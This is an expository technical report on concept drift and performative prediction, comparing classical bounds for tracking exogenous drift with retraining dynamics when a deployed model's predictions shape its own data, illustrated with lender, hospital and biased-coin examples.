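# Distribution shift caused by a learner's own outputs, compared with classical concept drift

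## What is drift, and when is the learner its cause?

Drift, or distribution shift, is a change in the data a machine learning model receives after training. A model applies patterns learned from past cases to new ones, which works as long as the new cases resemble the old. Theorists have studied drift since about 1990, mostly as the result of outside causes, such as changes in taste or the economy, or worn-out sensors. Since 2020, a separate body of work has studied drift that the learner itself causes.

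A lender predicts from applicants' finances whether they will default (fail to repay), and charges more interest where the predicted risk is higher. One year, borrowers lose their jobs in a recession and defaults rise. The recession would have happened whatever model the lender used. Another year, the economy is steady, but the model rates one group of applicants as risky, so the lender charges them more, and the larger repayments push some of them into default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) used the example of a high interest rate contributing to default to introduce the term "performative predictions" for predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict.

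In both years, the lender saw more defaults than its model predicted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that in the high-rate year, the model underestimates the risk because the rate based on its prediction adds to that risk. Withdrawing the surcharge would remove those extra defaults. In the other year, the extra defaults came from a recession that no choice of model would have prevented.

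### What can move

Write X for the features, the facts about a case that the model takes as input, and Y for the label, the outcome it predicts. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of features and label. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

For the lender, P(X) is the mix of applicants and P(Y|X) is the default rate among applicants with given features. P(Y) is the overall share of defaulters, and P(X|Y) is the mix of features among those who default and among those who repay. Both factorizations hold for any distribution. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) chooses between them by the direction of cause. It uses P(Y|X) · P(X) where the features determine the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and P(X|Y) · P(Y) where the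 label produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms.

The standard types of shift differ in which factor of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes. In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. In concept drift, in the narrow sense, P(Y|X) changes.

Suppose 80 per cent of applicants are salaried, with a default rate of 5 per cent, and 20 per cent are self-employed, with a default rate of 20 per cent. The overall default rate is then 8 per cent.

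- Covariate shift: the mix moves to half and half, and each group's default rate stays where it was. The overall rate climbs to 12.5 per cent, yet a model that predicts 5 and 20 per cent is still right about both groups.
- Concept drift in the narrow sense: the mix stays the same, and the rate among the self-employed rises to 30 per cent. The overall rate reaches only 10 per cent, but the model is now wrong about every self-employed applicant.
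- Label shift: the overall rate doubles to 16 per cent, and the profiles of defaulters and repayers stay the same. By Bayes' rule the self-employed now default at about 35 per cent and the salaried at about 10 per cent.

The overall default rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the model needs replacing. The label shift case also shows that the types overlap, since a change in P(Y) usually changes P(Y|X) too. Covariate shift can also cause harm. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a model trained mostly on younger patients, which may do badly on older ones simply because the training data included few of them.

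Several factors can also change at once. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, reports that P(X) and P(Y|X) change together in many real applications, although Moreno-Torres and colleagues had set such cases aside as rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. The recession, for example, would plausibly change both who applies for credit and how often each kind of applicant defaults.

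### What moves it

Knowing which factor changed does not explain why it changed. A change in P(Y|X) can come from a new causal mechanism, a shift in an unobserved influence on both features and label, or biased selection of the data. According to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, these causes produce the same statistical signature but call for different remedies.

Exogenous drift is change in the data distribution that would have happened whatever the learner did. Endogenous drift is change caused by the learner's own predictions or deployed models. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) makes the same distinction and adds that real shifts are rarely purely one or the other. Decisions that people base on a model's output also count as the learner's doing, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) includes them in its account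 of endogenous shift. For example, if a loan officer reads a model's score and then sets the interest rate by hand, any resulting change in defaults is still endogenous.

Shifts are classified by which factor changes, regardless of cause, so each type can arise with or without the learner causing it. The hospital examples below come from Fybish and Susnjak, the examples about a news reader from Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues' *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (2013), and the classification of the lender's case from *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (2024).

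| What moves | Exogenous drift | Endogenous drift |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of features (covariate shift) | The population that a hospital serves grows older | A triage model changes which patients come to the hospital |
| The share of each label (label shift) | A crisis brings more articles about homes to live in, the topic a reader wants | High interest rates raise the share of borrowers who default |
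| The relation of labels to features (concept drift, narrow sense) | The reader buys a home and now wants articles about holiday houses | A readmission model prompts follow-up care that keeps high-risk patients out of hospital |

The lender's place in the table is open to dispute, because *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes the same feedback as a shift in the relation between features and repayment, which is concept drift in the narrow sense. In the invented figures, if a surcharge on the self-employed lifts their default rate from 20 to 30 per cent, their share of all defaulters grows from 50 to 60 per cent. This is not label shift in the strict sense, which would require the surcharge to add defaulters without changing their profile.

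Endogenous drift can also make a prediction wrong. The lender's forecast of default helps cause the default, whereas a hospital that acts on a forecast of readmission may prevent the readmission. The forecast then looks wrong in the records because the patients marked as high-risk stay well, and a new model trained on those records could learn that such patients need no help.

Applicants who know of the model may also change their payment patterns to score better. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider this harder to correct than the effect of the interest rate, which the lender could perhaps handle by predicting default separately for each rate.

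The learner can change its data even when no borrower behaves differently. A lender that refuses risky applicants never sees whether they would have repaid, so its next training set contains only loans its last model approved. In other systems, an old prediction replaces the true label. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of content moderation, where it is common to treat an older model's decisions as the ground truth for a newer one.

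### Learning round by round

Drift unfolds over time, and much of the theory about it uses a setting called online learning, in which the learner goes on learning while in use. Each round t has the same steps:

1. Predict. The features x_t of a new case arrive, and the learner predicts a label ŷ_t.
2. Observe. The learner sees the label y_t and incurs a loss if the prediction was wrong.
3. Update. The learner revises its model before the next case arrives.

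Statistical learning theory usually assumes that cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but online learning does not. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, describes online learning as a framework for worst-case conditions, and *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) presents it as a guessing game against an adversary who picks both the features and the label. The adversary is used to prove guarantees that hold however the data arise, and need not represent anyone hostile.

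These steps do not specify what causes drift. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) state that the learner's predictions may influence what comes next, but that the learner sees the outcome regardless of what it predicted. A real lender, by contrast, waits months or years for the outcome of a loan and sees no outcome for an application it refused.

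In the guarantees, the loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was. The simplest version, 0–1 loss, is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A hypothesis class is the set of prediction rules under consideration, such as all rules of the form "predict default if debt is at least k", with one rule for each value of k.

The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. The debt rules have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single applicant either label, but none of them can predict default for the smaller of two debts and repayment for the larger.

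Static regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single rule in the class, chosen with hindsight:

Regret = Σ_t loss(ŷ_t, y_t) − min_h Σ_t loss(h(x_t), y_t)

A learner that makes 12 mistakes where the best fixed rule makes 9 has a static regret of 3. Both counts use the data that actually occurred. If the lender's predictions helped to cause some of the defaults, another rule might have led to different data, and static regret does not account for this.

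### Two clashes of vocabulary

Researchers use "concept drift" broadly for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and target, and narrowly for a change in P(Y|X). Gama and colleagues define it formally in the broad sense, but introduce it as mainly a change in the relation between inputs and target, and call a change in P(Y|X) "real concept drift". Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, use the broad sense and note that others call a change in P(X) "data drift" and reserve "concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the narrow sense. When the lender's mix of applicants shifts to half and half, that is concept drift only in the broad sense. A report of "no concept drift" may therefore mean that nothing changed, or only that P(Y|X) stayed the same.

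"Endogenous" is more confusing, because its two meanings can lead to opposite classifications of the same drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a taxonomy that sorts drift by its causal origin. The taxonomy is based on a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its direct causes and on random noise. In this taxonomy, "exogenous drift" is a change in the distribution of variables that have no causes inside the model. "Endogenous drift" is a change in one of the equations, regardless of who or what changed it.

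If a recession makes borrowers on the same income more likely to default, the equation for default has changed, so the drift is endogenous in the taxonomy even though the lender did not cause it. A triage model might also change the ages of the patients who come to a hospital. If age has no cause within the causal model, the taxonomy would class that drift as exogenous, although the learner caused it. Work on feedback from deployed models instead calls drift endogenous when the learner causes it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), for example, uses "endogenous non-stationarity" for change that deploying a policy (a rule for choosing actions) itself provokes.

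## How does classical theory treat drift the learner does not cause?

Classical theory treats exogenous drift as a tracking problem. The correct rule changes slightly each round, and the learner tries to stay close to it using examples that are slightly out of date. Because the rule keeps changing, the learner cannot keep its error at zero. The goal is to determine how low it can keep the error for a given speed of drift.

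### A target that moves on its own

*Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) sets out the model that much later work builds on. Each case's features are drawn at random from a fixed distribution D. In round t, a target rule h_t determines the correct label, and the target may change between rounds. All the targets belong to one hypothesis class with VC dimension d. P(X) stays the same while P(Y|X) changes, so this is concept drift in the narrow sense.

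The model limits the speed of the target. Successive targets disagree on at most a share Δ of the cases that D produces:

Pr[h_t(x) ≠ h_{t+1}(x)] ≤ Δ

For the lender, Δ = 10⁻⁵ would mean that each time a new applicant arrives, the correct answer changes for at most one in 100,000 applicants. Without such a limit, the target could switch at random between "everyone defaults" and "no one defaults", and no learner could expect to be right more than half the time.

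A learner tracks the class with error ε if, after a start-up period, its chance of a mistake is at most ε in every round. This must hold for every distribution D and every sequence of targets that changes no faster than the allowed rate.

Helmbold and Long imagine an adversary who chooses D and the whole sequence of targets before any example appears. This makes the drift exogenous, because the learner's predictions depend on random examples drawn after the targets are fixed. The adversary may know the learner's algorithm and pick the worst sequence for it, but the targets would be the same if the learner predicted something else or nothing at all. Such an adversary is usually called oblivious, while an adaptive adversary chooses the data in reaction to the learner. With an oblivious adversary, a fixed rule's loss on the recorded data is also the loss it would have had in use, so static regret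 and policy regret (which compares the learner with a fixed model deployed throughout) are equal.

### How much of the past to use

Helmbold and Long's algorithm keeps only a window of the latest m examples and predicts with the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. A short window holds too few examples to separate good rules from bad ones, but in a long window many of the labels come from earlier targets.

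If the target changes on at most a fraction Δ of cases each round, a label that is i rounds old comes from a target that disagrees with the present one on at most a fraction iΔ of cases. Across a window of m examples, the error due to drift is therefore at most about mΔ.

The other part, the estimation error, depends on how clean the labels are. Suppose there is no drift and some rule in the class fits every label. A rule with error rate ε agrees with m random examples in a row with probability (1 − ε)^m, or about e^(−εm), so a few times 1/ε examples are usually enough to eliminate it. Eliminating every rule with error of at least ε in a class of VC dimension d takes about d/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor. After m examples, the remaining error is therefore about d/m.

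When labels are noisy, they may depart from every rule in the class in any way, which the literature calls the agnostic case. Even the best rule then disagrees with some examples, so a single disagreement no longer eliminates a rule, and the learner has to compare how often each rule is wrong. A frequency measured on m examples is typically off by about 1/√m, and the estimation error for the class as a whole is about √(d/m). In this case, error means how much the learner's error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the class.

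Adding the drift error gives the two trade-offs:

Noise-free: error ≈ d/m + mΔ

Noisy: excess error ≈ √(d/m) + mΔ

The sum is close to its minimum where the two terms are equal. In the noise-free case, d/m = mΔ gives a window of m ≈ √(d/Δ) and an error of about √(dΔ). In the noisy case, √(d/m) = mΔ gives a window of m ≈ (d/Δ²)^(1/3) and an error of about (dΔ)^(1/3).

Take d = 10, the VC dimension of rules that compute a weighted score from nine features and compare it with a cutoff, and Δ = 10⁻⁵. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the terms are:

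| Window m | Estimation error, noise-free (d/m) | Estimation error, noisy (√(d/m)) | Drift error (mΔ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4,640 | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |

The noise-free terms balance at 1,000 examples, with an error of about 0.01. The noisy terms balance at about 4,640 examples, with an error of about 0.046. At 100,000 examples the drift error reaches 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. More data therefore helps only up to a point, unlike when learning from a fixed distribution.

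Slower drift also reduces the error less when there is noise. If Δ falls to a tenth of its value, the error falls by a factor of about 3.2 without noise and about 2.2 with noise.

Helmbold and Long point out that the same arithmetic can be used to choose how often to sample. Their example is an assembly line whose machines slowly go out of alignment, where inspecting an item is expensive or destroys it. If the machines drift at a constant rate, inspecting more often reduces Δ, the drift between samples. In the noise-free case, halving the error requires inspecting four times as often.

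### What has been proved

When the target moves, there may be no rule that fits every example in the window, so the argument above about exposing bad rules does not apply directly. Helmbold and Long show that the current target very probably disagrees with only a few of the examples, and that a bad rule is very unlikely to do as well. Their algorithm achieves error ε if the drift rate is at most a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). Setting the derivation's √(dΔ) equal to ε and solving for Δ gives the same bound, apart from the logarithm.

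The proof assumes that the adversary fixes the targets in advance. Whether an example's label is outdated then depends only on that example's own random draw, so the number of outdated labels in the window stays close to its average. If the targets could react to earlier examples, the draws and the targets would no longer be independent, and this step would need a different argument.

Helmbold and Long also prove that, for small ε, no algorithm can tolerate drift of more than a constant times ε²/d for two common classes, halfspaces (which divide cases by a straight boundary) and boxes (which set a range for each feature). To explain the proof, they describe a truck driving along a dusty road. The truck is either spraying water or empty, with equal probability, and the learner must predict whether a random point on the road is wet. Points ahead of the truck are dry. Once the learner has seen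 any point behind the truck, it can predict every later point correctly, but on the first such point it can only guess.

If n trucks drive on n roads with a total speed of Δ, then after t rounds they have passed a share tΔ of all points, or tΔ/n on each road. The learner has probably not seen a point behind a given truck until t · tΔ/n reaches 1, which happens when t is about √(n/Δ). By then a new point has a chance of about √(nΔ) of lying behind some truck, and the learner is often still guessing. With 10 trucks and Δ = 10⁻⁵, this takes about 1,000 rounds, the same as the best noise-free window. The class of rules has VC dimension n, so the lower limit on the error matches √(dΔ).

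Later work has removed the logarithmic factor between the two results. In *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) credit Long's *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (1999) with an algorithm that tolerates drift of order ε²/d for any class, even if the distribution of features also changes gradually.

Other results concern drift in the features. In *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, Bartlett (1992) kept the rule to be learned fixed and let the distribution of examples change by at most U per round. His upper bound on the error first falls as d/t, as it would without drift, and then levels off at order d^(2/3)U^(1/2). Barve and Long improved the dependence on d in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (1996). In their noise-free result, any algorithm that fits all its examples reaches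 error ε if U is at most of order ε²/(d log(1/ε)). This again gives an error of order √(dU), up to a logarithmic factor.

In the worst case, covariate shift raises error about as much as a change in the target concept, because the input distribution can move towards cases that used to be rare. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) gives an algorithm for when the distribution and the concept change together. Its long-run error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible even when only one of them changes.

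For noisy labels, Barve and Long let the whole joint distribution of features and labels drift. They show that an algorithm can achieve excess error ε when the drift rate is of order ε³/(d log(1/ε)), and that no algorithm can tolerate a rate above order ε³/d. Setting the drift rate Δ to ε³/d and solving for ε gives an excess error of order (dΔ)^(1/3), as in the window derivation. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, credit Long with achieving this error without the logarithm.

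### Benign and malicious adversaries

Early in the development of this theory, *Learning Time-varying Concepts* (Kuh, Petsche and Rivest, 1990) distinguished two adversaries. A benign adversary changes the target independently of the learner's current hypothesis, so the drift is exogenous in the terms used here. A malicious adversary uses information about the learner and its hypothesis to choose changes that raise the error, so the drift is endogenous. Helmbold and Long noted that, unlike in their own model, the adversary in many of Kuh and colleagues' main results has access to the examples the learner has already seen.

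Kuh and colleagues compared the two adversaries in a model simple enough to solve. The cases are points spread evenly around a circle, and the target is a semicircle. Points inside it have label 1 and the others have label 0. In each round the adversary may rotate the semicircle by up to πγ radians, which changes the labels of at most a share γ of the points, so γ is a drift rate like Δ.

The learner in this model is conservative, meaning it changes its hypothesis only after a mistake. To find the best that any conservative learner could do, Kuh and colleagues let it learn the target's exact position after each mistake.

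The malicious adversary flips a coin after each mistake to choose a direction, then rotates the semicircle that way at full speed until the next mistake. One round after a mistake, the hypothesis is wrong on a share γ of the points. After two rounds it is wrong on 2γ, and after k rounds on kγ. The chance of getting through k rounds without a mistake is

(1 − γ)(1 − 2γ)…(1 − kγ) ≈ e^(−γk²/2)

Summing this over k gives an average of about √(π/(2γ)) rounds between mistakes. The mistake rate is the inverse, √(2γ/π). Kuh and colleagues obtained the same rate by modelling the process as a Markov chain (a random process whose next state depends only on its current one).

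In the benign case, the adversary chooses a new direction at random in every round. The semicircle's movements often cancel out, so after k rounds it has typically moved by only about √k steps, and the hypothesis is wrong on about √k · γ of the points. The chance of a mistake adds up over k rounds to about k^(3/2)γ, which reaches 1 after about γ^(−2/3) rounds. This rough argument gives the mistake rate that Kuh and colleagues report, O(γ^(2/3)).

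Kuh, Petsche and Rivest simulated both cases in a follow-up, *Incrementally Learning Time-varying Half-planes* (1991), with a million rounds for each data point. The mistake rate against the benign adversary fitted 0.6γ^(2/3). At γ = 10⁻⁴, that is one mistake in about 770 rounds, compared with one in about 125 against the adversary that reacts. They also tested a learner without the extra help, which rotates its semicircle just far enough to correct each mistake. Its mistake rate against the reacting adversary was higher by a factor of only π/2, so the square-root dependence on γ does not require the idealised learner.

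### Reaction or direction?

The malicious adversary not only reacts to the learner but also keeps moving in one direction between mistakes, while the benign one changes direction at random. These figures therefore don't by themselves show that drift is harder to track when it reacts to the learner.

The two differences can be separated with a calculation that is this report's own, not Kuh and colleagues'. Suppose the semicircle rotates clockwise at full speed in every round, whatever the learner does. This adversary is benign by their definition. Each mistake shows the learner where the target is, and the target then moves away. After k rounds the hypothesis is wrong on a share kγ of the points, exactly as with the malicious adversary, so the mistake rate is also the same, √(2γ/π). For this learner, the gap between γ^(1/2) and γ^(2/3) therefore comes from the persistent direction of the drift,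 and the adversary's reaction to the learner adds nothing by itself.

The window derivation gives the same exponent of two-thirds on Δ. If the target wanders at random, the drift error over m rounds is about √m · Δ instead of mΔ. Balancing this against d/m gives an error of about d^(1/3)Δ^(2/3).

The adversary's reactions could still matter against a better learner. If the semicircle always turns clockwise, a learner could work out its speed, rotate its hypothesis to match, and make almost no mistakes. Kuh and colleagues exclude this by requiring the learner to be conservative, which they acknowledge rules out algorithms that try to predict the adversary's movements. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, report that Freund and Mansour later improved on the (dΔ)^(1/3) bound for drift with a constant rate.

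An adversary that watches the learner could defeat such extrapolation by turning back as soon as the learner has worked out the direction, but an oblivious adversary can do nearly as well. It can fix all its moves in advance, flipping a coin to choose the direction every 1/√γ rounds or so. The learner cannot tell which way the semicircle is turning until a point falls in the narrow region where the two directions give different labels, which takes about 1/√γ rounds. By then the error has grown to the order of √γ, and the direction may soon change again. Helmbold and Long's trucks rely on the same kind of uncertainty, and their adversary never reacts to the learner. A high mistake rate is therefore weak evidence that the learner is causing the drift.

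### Choosing the window without knowing the drift rate

The best window depends on the drift rate Δ, which a real learner rarely knows. Helmbold and Long's algorithm does not take Δ as an input, but it sets its window from a target error, which it can achieve only if the drift is slow enough. If the economy is calm one year and turbulent the next, no single window suits both.

Hanneke and colleagues solved this for noise-free labels, with a drift rate Δ_t that can vary from round to round. Their method relies on a property of the best window. In the worked example, the best window has 1,000 examples, of which at most about 1 per cent, or 10, are out of date, and 10 is also the VC dimension. In general, at the best window length the number of outdated labels is about d, up to logarithms. The algorithm therefore extends its window into the past for as long as some rule in the class makes no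 more than about that many mistakes, both on the whole window and on each more recent part of it. Its error is, up to constants, the smallest value over all window lengths m of

(average drift since the examples in the window) + (d log(m/d))/m

plus a small term for the chance that the guarantee fails.

The expected number of mistakes can therefore grow more slowly than the number of rounds if the total drift Σ Δ_t does, and the share of wrong predictions then tends to zero. Hanneke and colleagues show that this condition is also necessary on the circle. Dynamic regret, which compares a learner with a changing sequence of models, leads to similar conditions on total movement.

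With noisy labels, counting mistakes does not work, because even the correct rule may be wrong many times in a window without drift. Measuring the drift directly is often impossible too, since the learner sees only one example from each round's distribution. Mazzetto and Upfal found a way around both problems, and so settled a question that Hanneke and Yang had posed in 2019. Their algorithm starts with the latest example and repeatedly doubles the window:

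1. Compare the latest r examples with the latest 2r, by finding the function in the class whose average differs most between the two sets.
2. If the difference is small enough to be explained by chance, double the window and repeat.
3. If it is larger, stop and use the latest r examples.

The comparison shows only whether doubling the window would do more harm than good, which is all the algorithm requires. It does not reveal how far the distribution has moved. With high probability, the algorithm's error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, apart from a very small logarithmic term. If there is no drift, the window grows to include at least half of the data.

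An adaptive window can also do better than one based on a cautious estimate of Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal's bound depends on the largest distance between the current distribution and any other in the window, not on the total distance the distribution has moved. If the distribution wanders at random, as the benign semicircle does, the best window for noisy labels balances √(d/m) against √m · Δ. By the same rough arithmetic as before, with d = 10 and Δ = 10⁻⁵, the best window grows from about 4,640 examples to about 316,000, and the error falls from 0.046 to about 0.006.

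The approach can also estimate a distribution itself, such as the shares of different items in an online retailer's sales. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, notes that with k possible items and a known drift rate Δ, the best window is of order (k/Δ²)^(1/3) and the error is of order (kΔ)^(1/3). These match the noisy case above, with k in place of d. His algorithm does not need to be given k or Δ, and the list of items can change over time.

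Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, replace the explicit window with wavelets, which describe a sequence by its changes over short and long stretches of time. The method shrinks all these changes, sets the small ones to zero as probable noise, and reconstructs the latest value from the rest. With the simplest wavelets, it has a guarantee similar to that of Mazzetto and Upfal's method but searches for the best-fitting rule only once, while theirs repeats the search a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the sample size. More complex wavelets can also follow a trend, whereas an average over a window always lags behind a steady one. In the paper's experiments, these more complex wavelets estimated the latest value more accurately than earlier methods.

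All these algorithms adapt to an unknown speed of drift, but their guarantees assume that the examples are independent. That assumption fails if each example's distribution depends on predictions the learner made from earlier examples.

### Noise and computing time

The bounds so far cover the number of examples but not computing time. Finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a window can take exponential time. Helmbold and Long gave a fast algorithm for halfspaces with noise-free labels, but its error is of order d√Δ, up to logarithms, instead of √(dΔ). With d = 10 and Δ = 10⁻⁵, that is about 0.03 instead of 0.01. Hanneke and colleagues removed the difference, up to a logarithm, for halfspaces when the boundary passes through the origin and the cases are spread evenly over a sphere.

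*Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a milder kind of noise. Under Massart noise, each label is flipped with a probability that the learner does not know and that may differ from case to case, but never exceeds a limit η below one half. With unlimited computing time, the excess error is √(dΔ/(1 − 2η)), up to logarithmic factors. The cube root in the earlier derivation therefore comes from allowing labels to be wrong in any pattern, not from random errors alone. In the worked example, with η = 1/3, the excess error would be about 0.017, compared with 0.046 in the agnostic case.

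Efficient algorithms seem unable to avoid the larger error term, of order Δ^(1/3). Ma and colleagues give the first efficient algorithm for drifting halfspaces with noisy labels. It assumes a margin, a minimum distance between every case and the boundary, and its error is at most η plus a term of order Δ^(1/3) divided by the margin, up to logarithms. They also give evidence that no efficient algorithm can improve on the exponent of one-third, even if every label has the same chance of being flipped. Their proof covers tests based on low-degree polynomials, a family that includes many known algorithms. Extending it to all efficient algorithms depends on a conjecture.

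The drift in their proof's hard case is also persistent and does not depend on the learner. The correct label is the same for every example until shortly before the end, when the boundary starts to move steadily in one direction. That direction is chosen at random, and the noise hides it from any low-degree test. At Δ = 10⁻⁵, ignoring the margin, the two exponents give excess errors of about 0.003 and 0.02.

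## What changes when the deployed model shapes the data?

The proofs behind drift tracking assume that nothing the learner does affects the data. Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption and replaced the sequence of distributions, one per round, with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results when the learner deploys the model with parameters θ. Parameters are the numbers that define a model, such as the weights in a credit score. For the lender, D(θ) describes the applicants and defaults it would see if it used model θ to set interest rates.

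The map is fixed and does not depend on earlier deployments. Deploying the same model in January and June produces the same distribution, whatever the lender used in between. This framework therefore has no exogenous drift, and the distribution changes only when the learner changes θ.

The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the distribution that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z = (X, Y) drawn from D(θ)

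Because θ appears twice, there are two ways to lower this risk, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call learning and steering in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means moving the data to a distribution with lower loss. With a fixed distribution, only learning is possible.

Two kinds of model can then count as a solution:

- A performatively optimal model, θ_PO, has the lowest performative risk.
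- A performatively stable model, θ_PS, is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

If the data do not respond to the model, both are simply the best model in the ordinary sense.

The idea of a stable prediction is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that people's reactions to published economic forecasts invalidate them. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954. Suppose the forecast ŷ and the outcome R(ŷ) that it causes both lie between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line y = ŷ at some point. A forecast at that point comes true, so no other forecast can be more accurate. When outcomes also depend on chance, a stable model still makes errors, and another model may make smaller ones.

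### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The feature X is +1 or −1, equally often whatever the model, and the model predicts that the outcome Y is 1 with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is

P(Y=1|X) = ½ + μX + εθX

Here μ is the effect of the feature itself and ε is the effect of the prediction. The loss is the squared difference between Y and the prediction. In this example, μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25.

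Suppose the learner deploys θ_t, collects plenty of data and retrains. Squared loss is smallest when the prediction equals the true probability, so the new model is

θ_{t+1} = μ + εθ_t

Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, and tends to about 0.267. The limit is the stable point, where θ = μ + εθ:

θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.267

To find the optimal point, write a = μ + εθ, so that the true probability is ½ + aX. The expected squared loss is the variance of Y plus the square of the prediction's error. Since X² = 1, this is

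PR(θ) = (¼ − a²) + (a − θ)² = ¼ − 2aθ + θ²

Substituting μ + εθ for a gives

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

The slope is zero where μ = (1 − 2ε)θ, so

θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4

| Deployed θ | Prediction when X = 1 | Actual share with Y = 1 | θ after retraining | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.267 (stable) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.267 | 0.1789 |
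| 0.4 (optimal) | 90% | 80% | 0.3 | 0.17 |

The stable model's predictions match the outcomes, while the optimal model's are too extreme, at 90 per cent where the true figure is 80. This error adds to the loss, but the more extreme prediction also makes the outcome less uncertain, which in this example reduces the loss by more.

On data from the stable model, θ = 0.4 looks worse than the stable model, with a loss of 0.197 compared with 0.179. Its loss falls to 0.17 only after it is deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. Retraining would even move a learner that started at the optimum away from it. On the data collected there, θ = 0.3 has the lowest loss, 0.16, but its loss rises to 0.175 once it is deployed.

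A lower performative risk means more accurate predictions, but these may not be good for the people they describe. The lender's equivalent of θ = 0.4 would be to overstate the risk of risky applicants, so that more of them default and their outcomes become easier to predict.

A prediction can also make itself less accurate, as when drivers crowd onto a road that an app has predicted to be clear. With ε = −0.25, retraining overshoots, giving 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1625 as it converges to 0.16. The optimum is about 0.133, so the best model understates the effect of X.

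### Drift that stops when the learner stops

To prove anything general, Perdomo and colleagues need a limit on how strongly the data respond. They call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and φ,

W₁(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖

The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two models' parameters. W₁ is the Wasserstein-1, or earth mover's, distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. If 5 per cent of borrowers switch from repaying (Y = 0) to defaulting (Y = 1) and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.05. If one feature shifts by 0.1 for every applicant, the distance is 0.1. In the coin example, raising θ by 0.2 changes the probability of Y = 1 by 5 percentage points for each value of X, so the map's sensitivity is ε = 0.25.

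In Helmbold and Long's model of classical drift, the world may change by up to Δ each round whatever the learner does. When the deployed model shapes the data, the change from one deployment to the next is at most ε‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖, which is ε times how far the learner moved its model. The sensitivity ε is still a property of the world, but it only scales the effect of the learner's updates. The drift therefore stops if the learner stops updating, whereas in the classical setting a learner that stops updating can fall further and further behind.

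The total drift is also limited in the coin example, whereas classical drift at a constant rate has no such limit. As the learner retrains from θ = 0, the probability of Y = 1 when X = 1 rises by 5 percentage points, then 1.25, then about 0.3, for a total of only 6.7 points over all rounds.

Stopping the drift does not guarantee a good model. A learner that stays at θ = 0 causes no drift, but its risk remains 0.25. Retraining causes drift but lowers the risk to 0.1789. Perdomo and colleagues accordingly present retraining as a natural route to equilibrium.

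### Why repeated retraining converges

The coin's convergence is an instance of a general theorem by Perdomo and colleagues. Besides ε-sensitivity, it makes two assumptions about the loss:

- Strong convexity: as a function of θ, the loss is bowl-shaped, with curvature of at least γ everywhere.
- Smoothness: moving a data point by a distance r changes the gradient, the slope of the loss in θ, by at most βr. A similar limit applies when θ changes.

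If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it:

‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^t · ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖

Lee and Zrnic write this condition as ε < μ/β. Their μ is the curvature and is unrelated to the μ of the coin.

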